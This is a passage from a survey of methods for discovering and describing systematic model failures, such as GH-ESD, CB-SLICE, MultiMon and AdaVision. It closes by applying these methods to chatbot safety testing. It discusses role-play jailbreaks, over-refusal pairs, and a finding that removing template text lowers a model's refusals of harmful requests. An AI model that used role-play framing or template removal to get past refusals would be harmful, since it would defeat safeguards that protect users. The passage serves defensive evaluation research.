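GH-ESD is mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise in an image. A detector may find five bicycles in a photograph and miss a sixth, so GH-ESD evaluates each object separately. The method has three steps.

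To propose descriptions, a language model reads a short account of the task and lists situations likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". A second set of descriptions comes from the data. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, captions regions of sample images. The language model then picks out recurring attributes, such as what is hiding an object, and turns them into sentences.

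**Matching them to objects.** The vision-language model looks at each object and judges whether the description fits. GH-ESD doesn't just record its answer. It takes the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" and calculates

match = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88.

To test a description, GH-ESD discards objects whose match score is 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by score and slides a window over them. In each window, it fits a straight line to see whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

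Taking the steepest of many lines makes a description more likely to pass by chance, especially since a window may hold as few as five objects. If five objects have matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector gets only the last one wrong, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test that used rank correlation and required statistical significance, and it did about equally well.

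Some examples show why such a test is necessary. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and "suitcases that will not close" both passed. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars", which sounds like an obvious weakness for a detector, because errors didn't rise consistently as images matched the description more closely. "Cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples to test.

### How well GH-ESD works

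Zhang and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose from just over 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, roads and faces. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, and collected the errors. Three experienced researchers then wrote 42 descriptions of weaknesses, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions.

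On the detection half, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. The gap was wider for false detections (0.64 against 0.51) than for missed objects (0.79 against 0.72). HiBug2 still scored 0.63 when it used the same language model as GH-ESD, so the language model doesn't explain the difference.

The dataset is easier than real data because the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the known weaknesses. GH-ESD therefore never had to separate a systematic weakness from scattered mistakes.

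Most of the score came from descriptions that the language model wrote without being given any images. Used alone, these scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for descriptions drawn from the images. This may be partly because researchers wrote the correct answers, and a language model was probably trained on a lot of text about what researchers think is difficult for a detector. A weakness that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

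GH-ESD also works on ordinary image classifiers. For a classifier that had to detect blond hair in celebrity photographs, GH-ESD scored 1.00, against 0.90 for Domino, 0.85 for LADDER and 0.64 for Bias-to-Text. On everyday photographs in which objects usually appeared against a particular kind of background, it scored between 0.64 and 0.69, while Domino scored at most 0.27 and LADDER at most 0.54.

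The descriptions can also help repair a model. Zhang and colleagues used GH-ESD to find images matching "bicycle partially occluded by a person" in a much larger training set, then retrained a detector with extra weight on those images. Its average precision on bicycles, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images. The two retraining methods differed in more than the choice of images, so the description may not account for the whole gain.

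### Naming the concepts behind an error

*CB-SLICE* tries to tie its descriptions to the causes of the errors with a concept bottleneck model. This kind of classifier first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a mole, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. If it gets the class wrong, the error comes either from predicting a concept incorrectly or from predicting the wrong class from the concepts.

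The method only partly reverses Domino's order. Its vocabulary exists in advance, but it names the groups after forming them.

It begins by finding which concepts matter to the errors. For each misclassified image, it sets a concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the class prediction moves:

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) × KL(y₀, y) + cᵢ × KL(y₁, y)

Here cᵢ is the predicted probability that concept i is present, y is the original class prediction, and y₀ and y₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent and present, respectively. KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The method averages this score over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

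Concepts score higher when they affect the class and the model is unsure about them. A concept that the model is confidently wrong about can score low. If the model is 99% sure that a bird is medium-sized, setting "medium size" to present changes almost nothing, and setting it to absent counts for only 1% of the score.

Next, the method clusters the misclassified images by the model's confidence in each of the chosen concepts. As in Domino, extra terms encourage each group to contain one type of error, here meaning images that share both their true concepts and their predicted ones. To name a group, the method changes each concept again and measures how much this alters an image's membership in the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords, each marked to show whether the model predicted it correctly.

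One group consisted of land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds. The keywords pointed to size as the cause, because the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. Water backgrounds were a less likely cause, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

In other groups, every keyword was a correct prediction, which suggests that the model had seen too few examples of that combination. Blond men without big noses, for instance, made up about 1.5% of the men in the portraits, while blond women without big noses made up about 22% of the women. Fixing the first kind of group requires better recognition of size, while fixing the second requires more pictures of the unusual combination.

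*CB-SLICE* compares precision-at-10 on four datasets with known weaknesses: birds, celebrity portraits, cats and dogs, and pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add up. These are the results for models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
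| Portraits | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Digit pairs | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had a large advantage in this test because its vocabulary included attributes that defined the known weaknesses. The bird concepts included the background, and the digit concepts included the colour red, which the researchers had planted as a misleading cue. Without those concepts, CB-SLICE would probably have done worse, and the researchers acknowledge that an incomplete set of concepts is a limitation.

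Results like these also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 for Domino on nominally the same bird dataset. One likely reason is that the CB-SLICE researchers drew their evaluation images from the training set, where land birds over water are rare, while the official evaluation set has a more even mix.

CB-SLICE can't be used directly on a chatbot, because a chatbot has no layer of named concepts that its answers must pass through. But the method's distinction between misjudging a concept and drawing the wrong conclusion from it has a parallel in chatbots, which may fail to recognise a harmful request, or recognise it and comply anyway.

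### Describing prompts

A prompt and its description are both text, so a safety tester doesn't need a model like CLIP to connect them. A language model can read twenty failing prompts and write a sentence about what they share, without a fixed list of phrases. Domino's captioning step would also work with an ordinary text embedding, but these embeddings mostly capture topic, so it would tend to return a topic even when the model's weakness was role-play.

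When a language model describes a group of failures freely, it can supply a plausible category that the data don't support. Asked why a chatbot fails on some prompts, it may answer "role-play" or "emotional manipulation" because people often write about these weaknesses. "Very distant cars" was a mistake of this kind, and GH-ESD caught it only by comparing the description with the errors. A tester can roughly check for this problem by also asking for categories without showing the model any prompts. If the model gives the same categories either way, the prompts had little effect on the description, although it may still be true. The paper on MultiMon, which uses a language model to find failures in systems that handle images and text, reports a similar check of whether the model could produce the failures without the data.

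For text, a simple counterpart to Domino's subtraction is to show the language model both passes and failures and ask how they differ. If the prompt contains only failures from a test of harmful requests, the model may well answer "harmful requests", for the same reason that Domino would answer "car" without the subtraction.

The choice of passes affects the answer. If the failures are role-play prompts about weapons and the passes are direct questions about weapons, the difference is role-play. If the passes are instead role-play prompts about other topics, the difference is weapons. A tester who doesn't know which matters should try both comparisons and see whether the model gives the same answer each time.

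Long conversations raise another problem, because the failure may happen in a single turn. For the description "faces partially hidden by objects", GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.80 when applied to each face separately, but 0.60 when applied to whole images. A description of an entire conversation may be just as imprecise, so it makes sense to record which turn drew the bad response and describe that turn along with what led up to it.

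### How broad a category should be

In the invented test of 5,000 harmful requests, the model failed on 40% of role-play prompts and 4% of the rest. This example illustrates the effect of narrowing a description.

| Description | Prompts that fit | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 5,000 | 650 | 13% | 100% |
| Role-play | 1,250 | 500 | 40% | 77% |
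| Role-play about weapons | 250 | 100 | 40% | 15% |
| One failing role-play prompt | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.2% |

"Harmful requests" covers every failure but also every pass, so it gives the developer nothing to act on. The model fails on 40% of role-play requests, three times its rate on harmful requests overall. Adding "about weapons" leaves the rate at 40% and excludes 400 failures, so it doesn't improve the description. The last description has a failure rate of 100%, but only because it covers a single prompt that failed, and it doesn't predict what the model will do with any other.

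A reasonable rule is to add detail to a description only as long as doing so clearly raises the failure rate among the prompts it covers. If a model fails only on role-play about weapons, for example, this rule leads to the description "role-play about weapons" rather than "role-play".

Narrow descriptions also produce more false leads by chance, because there are so many of them. In the GH-ESD comparison, HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, mostly of three tags, while GH-ESD produced 102 sentences. If each description of a harmless trait had a 5% chance of looking like a weakness, 3,666 such descriptions would produce about 183 false leads, and 102 would produce about five.

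GH-ESD's shorter list was also more accurate. A language model judged 74% of its descriptions relevant to a known weakness, and they covered 90% of the known weaknesses. For HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. The same language model had written GH-ESD's descriptions, so its judgments may have been biased towards them.

### Choosing the words

A description is only useful if people can apply it to a prompt they haven't seen. GH-ESD enforces this to some extent, because its second step needs a description that a model can check with a yes or no answer. "Asks the model to speak as a fictional character" meets this standard, but "manipulative prompts" doesn't, because two readers could easily disagree about what counts. "Prompts that trick the model" is worse, because nobody can apply it until they have seen whether the model failed.

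Sentences also keep the relationships between concepts, which tags lose. The tags "police" and "hacking" would fit both a request to hack a police database and an officer's question about how hackers work, and a model should treat these very differently.

Without guidance, a language model may produce names so general that they fit almost anything. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a list of banned words to try to prevent this. The researchers gave pairs of language models puzzles that a single model could usually solve, but split the information between the two so that they had to communicate. Another model then described what had gone wrong in failed conversations, without any suggestions about what to look for. The researchers collected 700 descriptions and clustered them by wording into 16 groups.

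The same model named each group. Sun and colleagues barred it from using "verify", "share", "communicate", "calculation" and several other general words because they feared it would otherwise give different problems the same empty name, such as "verification". The resulting names included "moved without confirming layout" and "ignored blocked cells in path", which describe what the models did.

The ban was only partly successful. One name, "failed to verify triangle existence", still contained a banned word. Nine others used "confirm", "check" or "validation" to express much the same idea, so ten of the 16 names still described a failure to check something. The model had mostly replaced one general word with another, although it also specified what the pair had failed to check. A safety team that banned "harmful" and "unsafe" might likewise get names containing "dangerous" and "inappropriate".

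Some of the names were also too narrow. Triangles come up in a triangle-counting puzzle, and "assumed incorrect word fit" came mainly from crosswords. Clustering by wording had probably grouped many of the failures by puzzle.

Sun and colleagues therefore sorted the 16 groups by hand into four broader problems: making claims that neither model's information supported, not asking the partner for missing facts, not combining the two sets of information, and accepting an answer without working it out again. These categories overlap, since two thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of the problems.

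Four experts then labelled 100 conversations for each problem. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether the models had combined their information, but only 0.40 on whether every claim had a source, because that meant checking each value in a long transcript. A category that requires checking every item may be hard to apply even if its definition is clear.

The broader categories were specific enough to act on. Adding one instruction for each problem to the models' prompts recovered about 38% of the performance they had lost by working in pairs (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). These were puzzle failures rather than safety failures, and nobody tested whether the 16 narrower names would have led to better instructions.

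## How MultiMon finds failures without labels

Every method described so far requires labels showing which outputs are wrong before it can look for a pattern in them. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presents MultiMon, which doesn't need these labels. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt built it to find failures in image generators, which draw a picture from a written prompt. Image generators resemble chatbots more than classifiers do, because many different pictures could be right for the same prompt.

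### Erroneous agreement

If two prompts with different meanings get the same output, at least one of the outputs should be wrong. Tong and colleagues call this erroneous agreement. For example, an image generator might draw the same number of cups for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". If it draws three, the second picture is wrong, and if it draws twenty, the first is wrong. Either way, knowing that the pictures match is enough to detect an error without seeing them.

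More exactly, let f(a) be the output for prompt a, and C(a) the set of outputs that would be correct for it. At least one output is wrong if

f(a) = f(b) and C(a) ∩ C(b) = ∅

The second condition requires that no output suit both prompts, which is stricter than requiring the prompts to differ in meaning. MultiMon produced the pair "a table with several books" and "a table with a few books", which fails this condition because a picture of four books would suit both.

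### From pairs to patterns

MultiMon checks for agreement by comparing the prompts' CLIP embeddings. Many image generators turn the prompt into a CLIP embedding and generate the picture from that, so two prompts with nearly the same embedding will probably produce similar pictures. This avoids generating the pictures, which at a minute each would take more than a year for the 616,767 captions in the larger of the study's two text collections.

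MultiMon first searches a collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP places close together although their meanings differ. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. To check that the meanings differ, it uses a second text model, DistilRoBERTa, and drops any pair whose similarity under that model is 0.7 or more. It keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. For example, if the two cup prompts scored 0.96 under CLIP, they would be candidates with a DistilRoBERTa score of 0.65, but MultiMon would drop them as paraphrases if that score were also 0.96.

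The second model stands in for a person judging what the sentences mean, and it can be wrong too. If it also barely distinguishes "few" from "many", it will rate the cup prompts as similar and MultiMon will exclude them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score above 0.7, and say they set the limit low to keep out duplicates. MultiMon is therefore best at finding CLIP's weaknesses that the second model doesn't share.

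Next, a language model reads the 150 pairs and names the general kinds of difference that the embeddings fail to capture. Its descriptions must be specific enough that someone could write new examples from them. In the last step, a language model takes one description at a time and writes 82 new pairs to fit it. A pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. The researchers chose that threshold because, when they looked at generated pictures, the error rate jumped there to about 65% of pairs.

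### The patterns it found

The researchers asked three language models, three times each, to name the patterns in pairs from two collections. GPT-4 named 14 patterns, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. GPT-4 then wrote new pairs from every description, and the table shows how often the pairs for each description succeeded.

| What the embeddings fail to capture | GPT-4's description | Claude's description | GPT-3.5's description |
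|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Vague quantity (few or many) | 98.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Timing (happening or about to happen) | 96.2% | 98.7% | – |
| Who does what to whom | 91.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Presence or absence of an object | 91.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Location | 89.6% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Subtle differences in meaning | 86.6% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| Exact number | 72.0% | – | 68.5% |
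| Near-synonyms | 65.9% | – | 56.1% |
| Intensity of an action | 62.5% | 64.6% | 42.3% |
| Identity, such as age or gender | 62.2% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Action or state | 41.5% | 59.8% | – |
| Attributes, such as colour | 35.3% | – | 18.4% |
| Words with two meanings | 1.2% | 47.9% | – |

The paper reports that 12 of the 14 patterns succeed at least half the time, but these figures show 11 for GPT-4's descriptions. The patterns also overlap. "A sky without clouds" is an example of both negation and absence, so the 14 patterns represent fewer than 14 separate weaknesses in CLIP.

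The success rate depends on the model that writes the new pairs as well as on the description. When GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs from GPT-4's descriptions, the rate fell from 98.7% to 0% for vague quantities and from 96.2% to 4.2% for timing. CLIP hadn't changed, so GPT-3.5 must have written pairs that didn't fit the descriptions as well. A safety tester who gets few failures from newly written prompts should therefore read the prompts before rejecting the category.

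A high success rate shows that CLIP represents two sentences as similar, which is correct if they describe the same picture. It therefore doesn't prove that anything went wrong, especially with near-synonyms.

To test whether the pairs cause real errors, the researchers generated pictures for 100 of MultiMon's pairs, using one of four image generators for each pair. Two of the researchers looked at each picture alongside both prompts and judged whether it matched the first, the second or neither, without knowing whether the pair came from MultiMon or a comparison system. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its two pictures was wrong. By this measure, 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, against about 20% for the comparison system. Because one wrong picture is enough for a pair to fail, as few as 40% of MultiMon's pictures may have been wrong. The researchers also judged that in about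 9% of MultiMon's pairs, both prompts described the same picture.

### Two controls

Tong and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the scraped pairs had contributed anything to the language model's list of patterns.

In one test, GPT-4 had to name an embedding model's likely failures without seeing any pairs. It named only two of the 14 patterns: words with two meanings, and subtle differences. New pairs written from these descriptions succeeded 4.9% and 53.7% of the time, for an average of 29.3%. So GPT-4 hadn't simply recalled the 14 patterns from its training data.

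The other control was the comparison system in the picture test, which gave the language model random pairs of captions instead of pairs that CLIP confuses, and left the later steps unchanged. The language model still found patterns and wrote sensible pairs, such as "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall", but these caused errors only a quarter as often as MultiMon's pairs.

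The random pairs may have been too easy a comparison. The landscape prompts describe quite different scenes, while many of MultiMon's pairs differ by a word or two. A generator might do badly on any pair that similar, whether or not CLIP confuses the two prompts. A harder control would use random pairs that also differ by only a word or two.

A study of text prompts needs both controls because each rules out a different explanation. The control without examples tests whether the language model can list the weaknesses from its training alone, without using the data. The random-pair control could miss this, since unrelated examples might keep the model from listing weaknesses it would otherwise produce. That control instead tests whether any examples would do, even ones that aren't failures.

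In the invented test of 5,000 harmful requests, where role-play prompts failed 40% of the time and the rest 4%, a tester would ask a language model for categories three times. The tester would give it no prompts the first time, random prompts described as failures the second, and the real failures the third. Another model would then write new prompts for every category. If only the real failures lead to "role-play", and new role-play prompts fail about 40% of the time, the failure data helped the tester find a real weakness. If the model suggests "role-play" every time, the weakness is still real, but the tester could have found it without collecting any failures. If the random prompts led to "weapons", new weapons prompts would fail about 13% of the time, the same rate as the whole test.

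The first control matters more now than in 2023 because a current language model has probably read lists of known jailbreaks and can guess more of the categories in advance.

### The effect of the corpus

MultiMon can only find patterns that appear in its collection of sentences. It found the problem with timing only in captions of everyday photographs, and the problem with exact numbers only in SNLI, a set of sentences written for research on logical inference. The language model also receives at most 150 pairs, about one in 14,000 of the over 2.1 million candidates from the photograph captions. These were the pairs CLIP rated most similar, and they may all illustrate a few extreme weaknesses.

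Filtering the collection can make the search more relevant. When the researchers kept only pairs whose difference mattered to self-driving cars, MultiMon returned five patterns, four of which had success rates above 95%. One pattern concerned how closely a car follows a truck. A safety tester could restrict the search to, say, medical questions so that a more common topic doesn't fill the 150 places.

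Some failures also appeared in image generators that don't use CLIP. Tong and colleagues tried 27 prompts on DeepFloyd, which uses a text model called T5, and on DALL-E 3, whose text encoder is proprietary. About 70% produced errors on each. This suggests that different encoders fail in similar ways, perhaps because their training texts are alike. However, the researchers took the prompts from the paper's own figures, where they had been chosen as striking failures, and didn't test ordinary prompts for comparison. When they ran MultiMon on T5 from the beginning, it found eight failure patterns, including confusion between "he" and "they" that didn't appear with CLIP.

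The researchers also tested an image generator's safety filter and sent the results to its developer before publishing.

### Negation and quantity in newer tests

The image generators in the study date from 2023 or earlier, but later work shows that CLIP and similar models still handle negation badly. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked such models to choose the right caption for an image from four options in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. Most scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. On one set of images, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described what the image contained, but only 3% of the time when it described what was missing. The 3% is far below chance because the models tended to ignore the word "not" and would pick "this image does not include a dog" for a photograph of a dog. Larger models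 and newer designs did no better.

This is probably because people rarely describe what isn't in a picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a very large training collection, use negation to describe something about the image. About 1.7% count objects, and 3.2% contain the word "black". More data of the same kind leaves these shares roughly unchanged, and the researchers found that adding data or parameters was unlikely to fix the problem.

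Quantity is harder to summarise. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes counting as a documented weakness of models built on encoders like CLIP. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested number words, but not "few" and "many", in five image generators. They made pairs of images from the same random starting noise, changing only the number in the prompt. For requests between two and eight objects, the prompt with the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed. For requests between 12 and 25, the range was 47% to 78%, where 50% means that the number has no consistent effect. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, the generators drew exactly the right number in at most 21% of pictures.

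The two generators that did best above ten use language models as their text encoders. But SDXL, which uses only CLIP, did better than a generator that combines CLIP with T5, so the text encoder doesn't fully explain the differences in performance.

### What similar embeddings can and can't show

MultiMon assumes that similar embeddings lead to similar outputs. This is only roughly true. Recent work shows that similar embeddings can lead to different outputs, and that dissimilar embeddings can lead to similar ones.

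Two captions can have similar embeddings that still encode the difference in their meaning. CLIP, for example, represents negation but mostly fails to use it when matching text to images. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, took 4,000 captions and had a language model write a negated version of each. Using one of the middle layers of CLIP's text encoder, a simple linear classifier could tell the originals from the negated versions at least 99% of the time. The researchers then adjusted CLIP's embeddings using the direction the classifier had learned. On 900 searches such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", the share of top results that matched the request rose from 45% to 54%.

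A model built on CLIP's image encoder may use information that CLIP itself does not. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about images using CLIP's own image encoder. Each model had to match two pictures with two captions that differed only in "left" and "right". CLIP matched both correctly for 1.9% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 for 93.2%, where guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder's separate representations of many small parts of the image, while CLIP uses a single summary of the whole image. A tester who flagged these pictures because their summaries were similar would have predicted failures in LLaVA-1.5 that mostly didn't happen.

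Errors can also arise after the text is encoded, and comparing embeddings would miss them. Yue and Vance found that one generator's text representation contained large numbers in the right order, but the number of objects in its pictures didn't follow them. They found the error by comparing outputs, which required people to count the objects in 3,088 pictures.

### Erroneous agreement and refusals

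Tong and colleagues note that erroneous agreement could in principle apply to any system, including language models. In the simplest safety version, a model makes a mistake if it treats a harmful request and a harmless one alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses such a pair, "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?", to illustrate over-refusal.

| Response to the harmful request | Response to the harmless request | What went wrong | Does erroneous agreement find it? |
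|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Nothing | – |
| Answers | Answers | Harmful compliance | Yes |
| Refuses | Refuses | Over-refusal | Yes |
| Answers | Refuses | Both failures | No, because the responses differ |

The last row should be fairly rare. If a model answers 40% of the harmful requests and independently refuses 10% of the harmless ones, 42% of pairs show erroneous agreement and 4% fail in both ways.

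A more basic difficulty is that two different requests often need the same decision, whereas two different image prompts usually need different pictures. A model should refuse to help with both fraud and poisoning, for example, although the topics have little in common. A second text model can estimate whether two requests differ in meaning, but they have to differ in whether the model should answer them, so somebody has to label each one as harmful or harmless. MultiMon then loses its main advantage, which is that it works without labels, and a tester who has the labels can find failures by judging each response separately, without pairs.

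Pairs can still help explain a failure. If two prompts differ only in whether the user has permission to access an account, and a model answers both, it has probably ignored the permission. MultiMon's instructions concentrate on differences, but the language model that names the patterns should also look for what the prompts in a pair share. For example, if a model answers both harmful and harmless role-play prompts but can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the user asks directly, the language model should look for the role-play framing as well as the difference in harm.

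The pairs need to be closely matched for this to work. The two "shoot" questions share almost nothing except that word. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps the event or institution the same and changes what the user wants, so one prompt asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to persuade people. Training on such pairs sharply reduced over-refusal in its tests. *SameFact* (2026) matches its pairs more closely. It has 300 pairs of situations for AI agents, and in each pair the proposed action is identical and exactly one fact determines whether it is safe. All the pairs passed automatic checks, but when two people reviewed 120 of them, at least one reviewer rejected 15 (12.5%) on one or more of the five criteria.

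Some requests have no clear harmless counterpart. In other cases, a cautious, partial answer may be acceptable for both requests in a pair, just as a picture of four books suits both "several" and "a few". Giving both the same answer would then not be a mistake.

Looking for erroneous agreement also misses cases where two requests should get the same response but don't. For example, a model might refuse a direct request for weapon instructions but answer the same request in a role-play. A tester looking for jailbreaks should therefore compare each request with a reworded version as well as with a harmless counterpart.

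### Replacing the embedding test

MultiMon could scan hundreds of thousands of captions because an outside encoder let it guess, with little compute, what the generators would do. Testers have no equivalent for chatbots, which don't compress the prompt into a single embedding from an outside encoder before answering. Each word can affect the response through many layers, and two prompts with nearly the same text embedding may get opposite responses. To know whether the responses agree, a tester generally has to generate them and have a judge read them.

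Researchers had to do the same kind of manual work when they applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) searched automatically for pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar but another image model, DINOv2, represents as different. The search produced only candidates, so the researchers then had to write questions about the images, run GPT-4V on them and check the answers by hand, which gave 204 confirmed errors.

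Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, found a partial replacement for language models. Two of them had also worked on MultiMon. Their method, TED, looks for instructions about style that have unexpected side effects, such as an instruction to be "enthusiastic" that makes an article dishonest. For each phrase w, it calculates

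g(w) = average of ∇ₑ log P(o | x)

Here x is a prompt without the phrase, o is the model's output when the phrase is included, and e is the model's internal representation of the first word the user typed. The gradient g(w) is the direction to move e to make the model more likely to output o. If "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" have nearly the same gradient direction, they probably affect the output in similar ways. TED then looks for pairs of phrases that have similar gradient directions but that people expect to have different effects.

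On writing tasks with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, the side effects that TED predicted appeared 79.7% of the time on average, compared with 48.1% for pairs chosen from people's expectations alone. A GPT-4 judge rated "enthusiastic" articles more dishonest than plain ones in 97% of comparisons. Mismatches between a model's behaviour and human expectations can therefore reveal failures in language models too. But TED requires access to the model's gradients, and three people had to assess each of 1,260 pairs of phrases. It also tests the effects of style instructions, which is a different problem from deciding what to refuse.

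For refusals, a developer with the model's weights might compare internal activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so the developer could look for harmful and harmless requests with similar refusal activations and generate responses only for those. In the paper's tests, removing the standard template text that follows a user's message reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%. The template text evidently contributes to the refusal, so activations taken before it might predict refusals poorly. Even good predictions would only shorten the list of prompts to run, and a judge would still have to read the responses.

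## Checking that a described category is a real weakness

A group of failures can match its description and still mislead people about the model. Slice discovery methods look for groups with many errors, so they may pick out only the errors from a larger group that the model mostly classifies correctly. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the 10% that the classifier got wrong, someone looking at them would conclude that the classifier's accuracy on zebras with people is 0%.

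The way methods rank groups can favor those that leave out correctly classified images. PlaneSpot, for example, ranks groups by error rate times number of errors. Ten misclassified zebra images score 10 on their own, but only 1 if the group also includes the 90 zebra images that the classifier got right.

To find out whether a description names a real weakness, a tester needs the performance gap:

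performance gap = success rate on the comparison set − success rate on all examples that fit the description

If the classifier correctly labels 90% of all zebra photographs and 90% of those with people, its accuracy is no lower for zebras with people. The tester can't learn this from the ten errors, because the method selected them for being errors, so the tester has to check other photographs of zebras with people.

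### Testing descriptions written by a program

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on Domino. They chose six kinds of object, including bananas, brooms and candles, and had Domino describe where two classifiers failed on them, using two captioning methods. They discarded descriptions that made no sense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", or left out the object. This removed 62% of one method's descriptions and 33% of the other's. For each remaining description, they used CLIP to search five billion web images and labelled the first 50 that fit.

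The stronger classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 11.5% of ordinary test images, but on only 8.6% of the images that fit one method's descriptions and 7.3% of those that fit the other's. One description, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", was coherent, but the classifier failed on only 10% of the new images that fit it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's descriptions had failure rates close to the baseline, but that baseline came from ordinary test images, for which failure was defined differently. A classifier could be marked wrong there for naming another object in the picture. When the researchers searched the web images for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana", ViT-H/14 failed on 1.3% of the results. Domino's descriptions therefore did lead to harder images, but the failure rate was only 6 or 7 percentage points higher on average, less than the 10-point margin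 that Domino's developers used.

The same paper presents AdaVision, in which a person proposes a description, tests the classifier on new images and revises the description. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of images that fit the resulting descriptions. The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, since the researchers kept the five descriptions per object with the most failures during testing. But they excluded images that users had already seen when calculating the failure rate, and a second classifier, which the users hadn't tested, failed on 56.9%.

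These descriptions also helped with repairs. Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 images that fit AdaVision's descriptions, and its accuracy on other images that fit the descriptions rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Retraining on 600 plain photographs of the same objects raised that accuracy to only 82.5%.

### Testing descriptions written by people

Domino's weak descriptions might come from its captioning, in which case a person looking at the same groups could describe them better. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had some knowledge of machine learning.

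The researchers trained a fairly small image model, ResNet-18, to detect objects in everyday photographs. They collected 60 groups of images showing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot produced 20 groups each, and the other 20 were random selections of the model's errors. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 images and wrote a description of where the model did badly in each group. The students didn't know which method had produced a group. Three students described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

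To test a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank the images of that object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit, without knowing which method had produced the group or how often the model was wrong on the images they chose. They also wrote down rules for what counted as a match, such as that a picture of "people feeding a giraffe" had to show a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to have food.

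At least 15 matching images were found for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and the other 44 were left out. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 images that CLIP retrieved using only the object's name.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Standard error | Average number of images that fit, out of 20 |
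|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors (p < 0.001). PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could easily be chance (p = 0.38), and its disadvantage against Domino was just short of significance (p = 0.06). So slice discovery can help people find real weaknesses, but even with Domino, more than a quarter of the testable descriptions were wrong.

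The researchers had to drop some descriptions without testing them, which adds some uncertainty. They dropped more of Domino's descriptions than of those based on random errors, perhaps because Domino's were more specific. If every dropped description was wrong, the share of correct descriptions would fall to a little over half for Domino and to 30% for random errors.

### Coherent groups and wrong descriptions

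The number of images that fit a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Among the descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups, this number had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. With about 85 descriptions, a weak relationship is still possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

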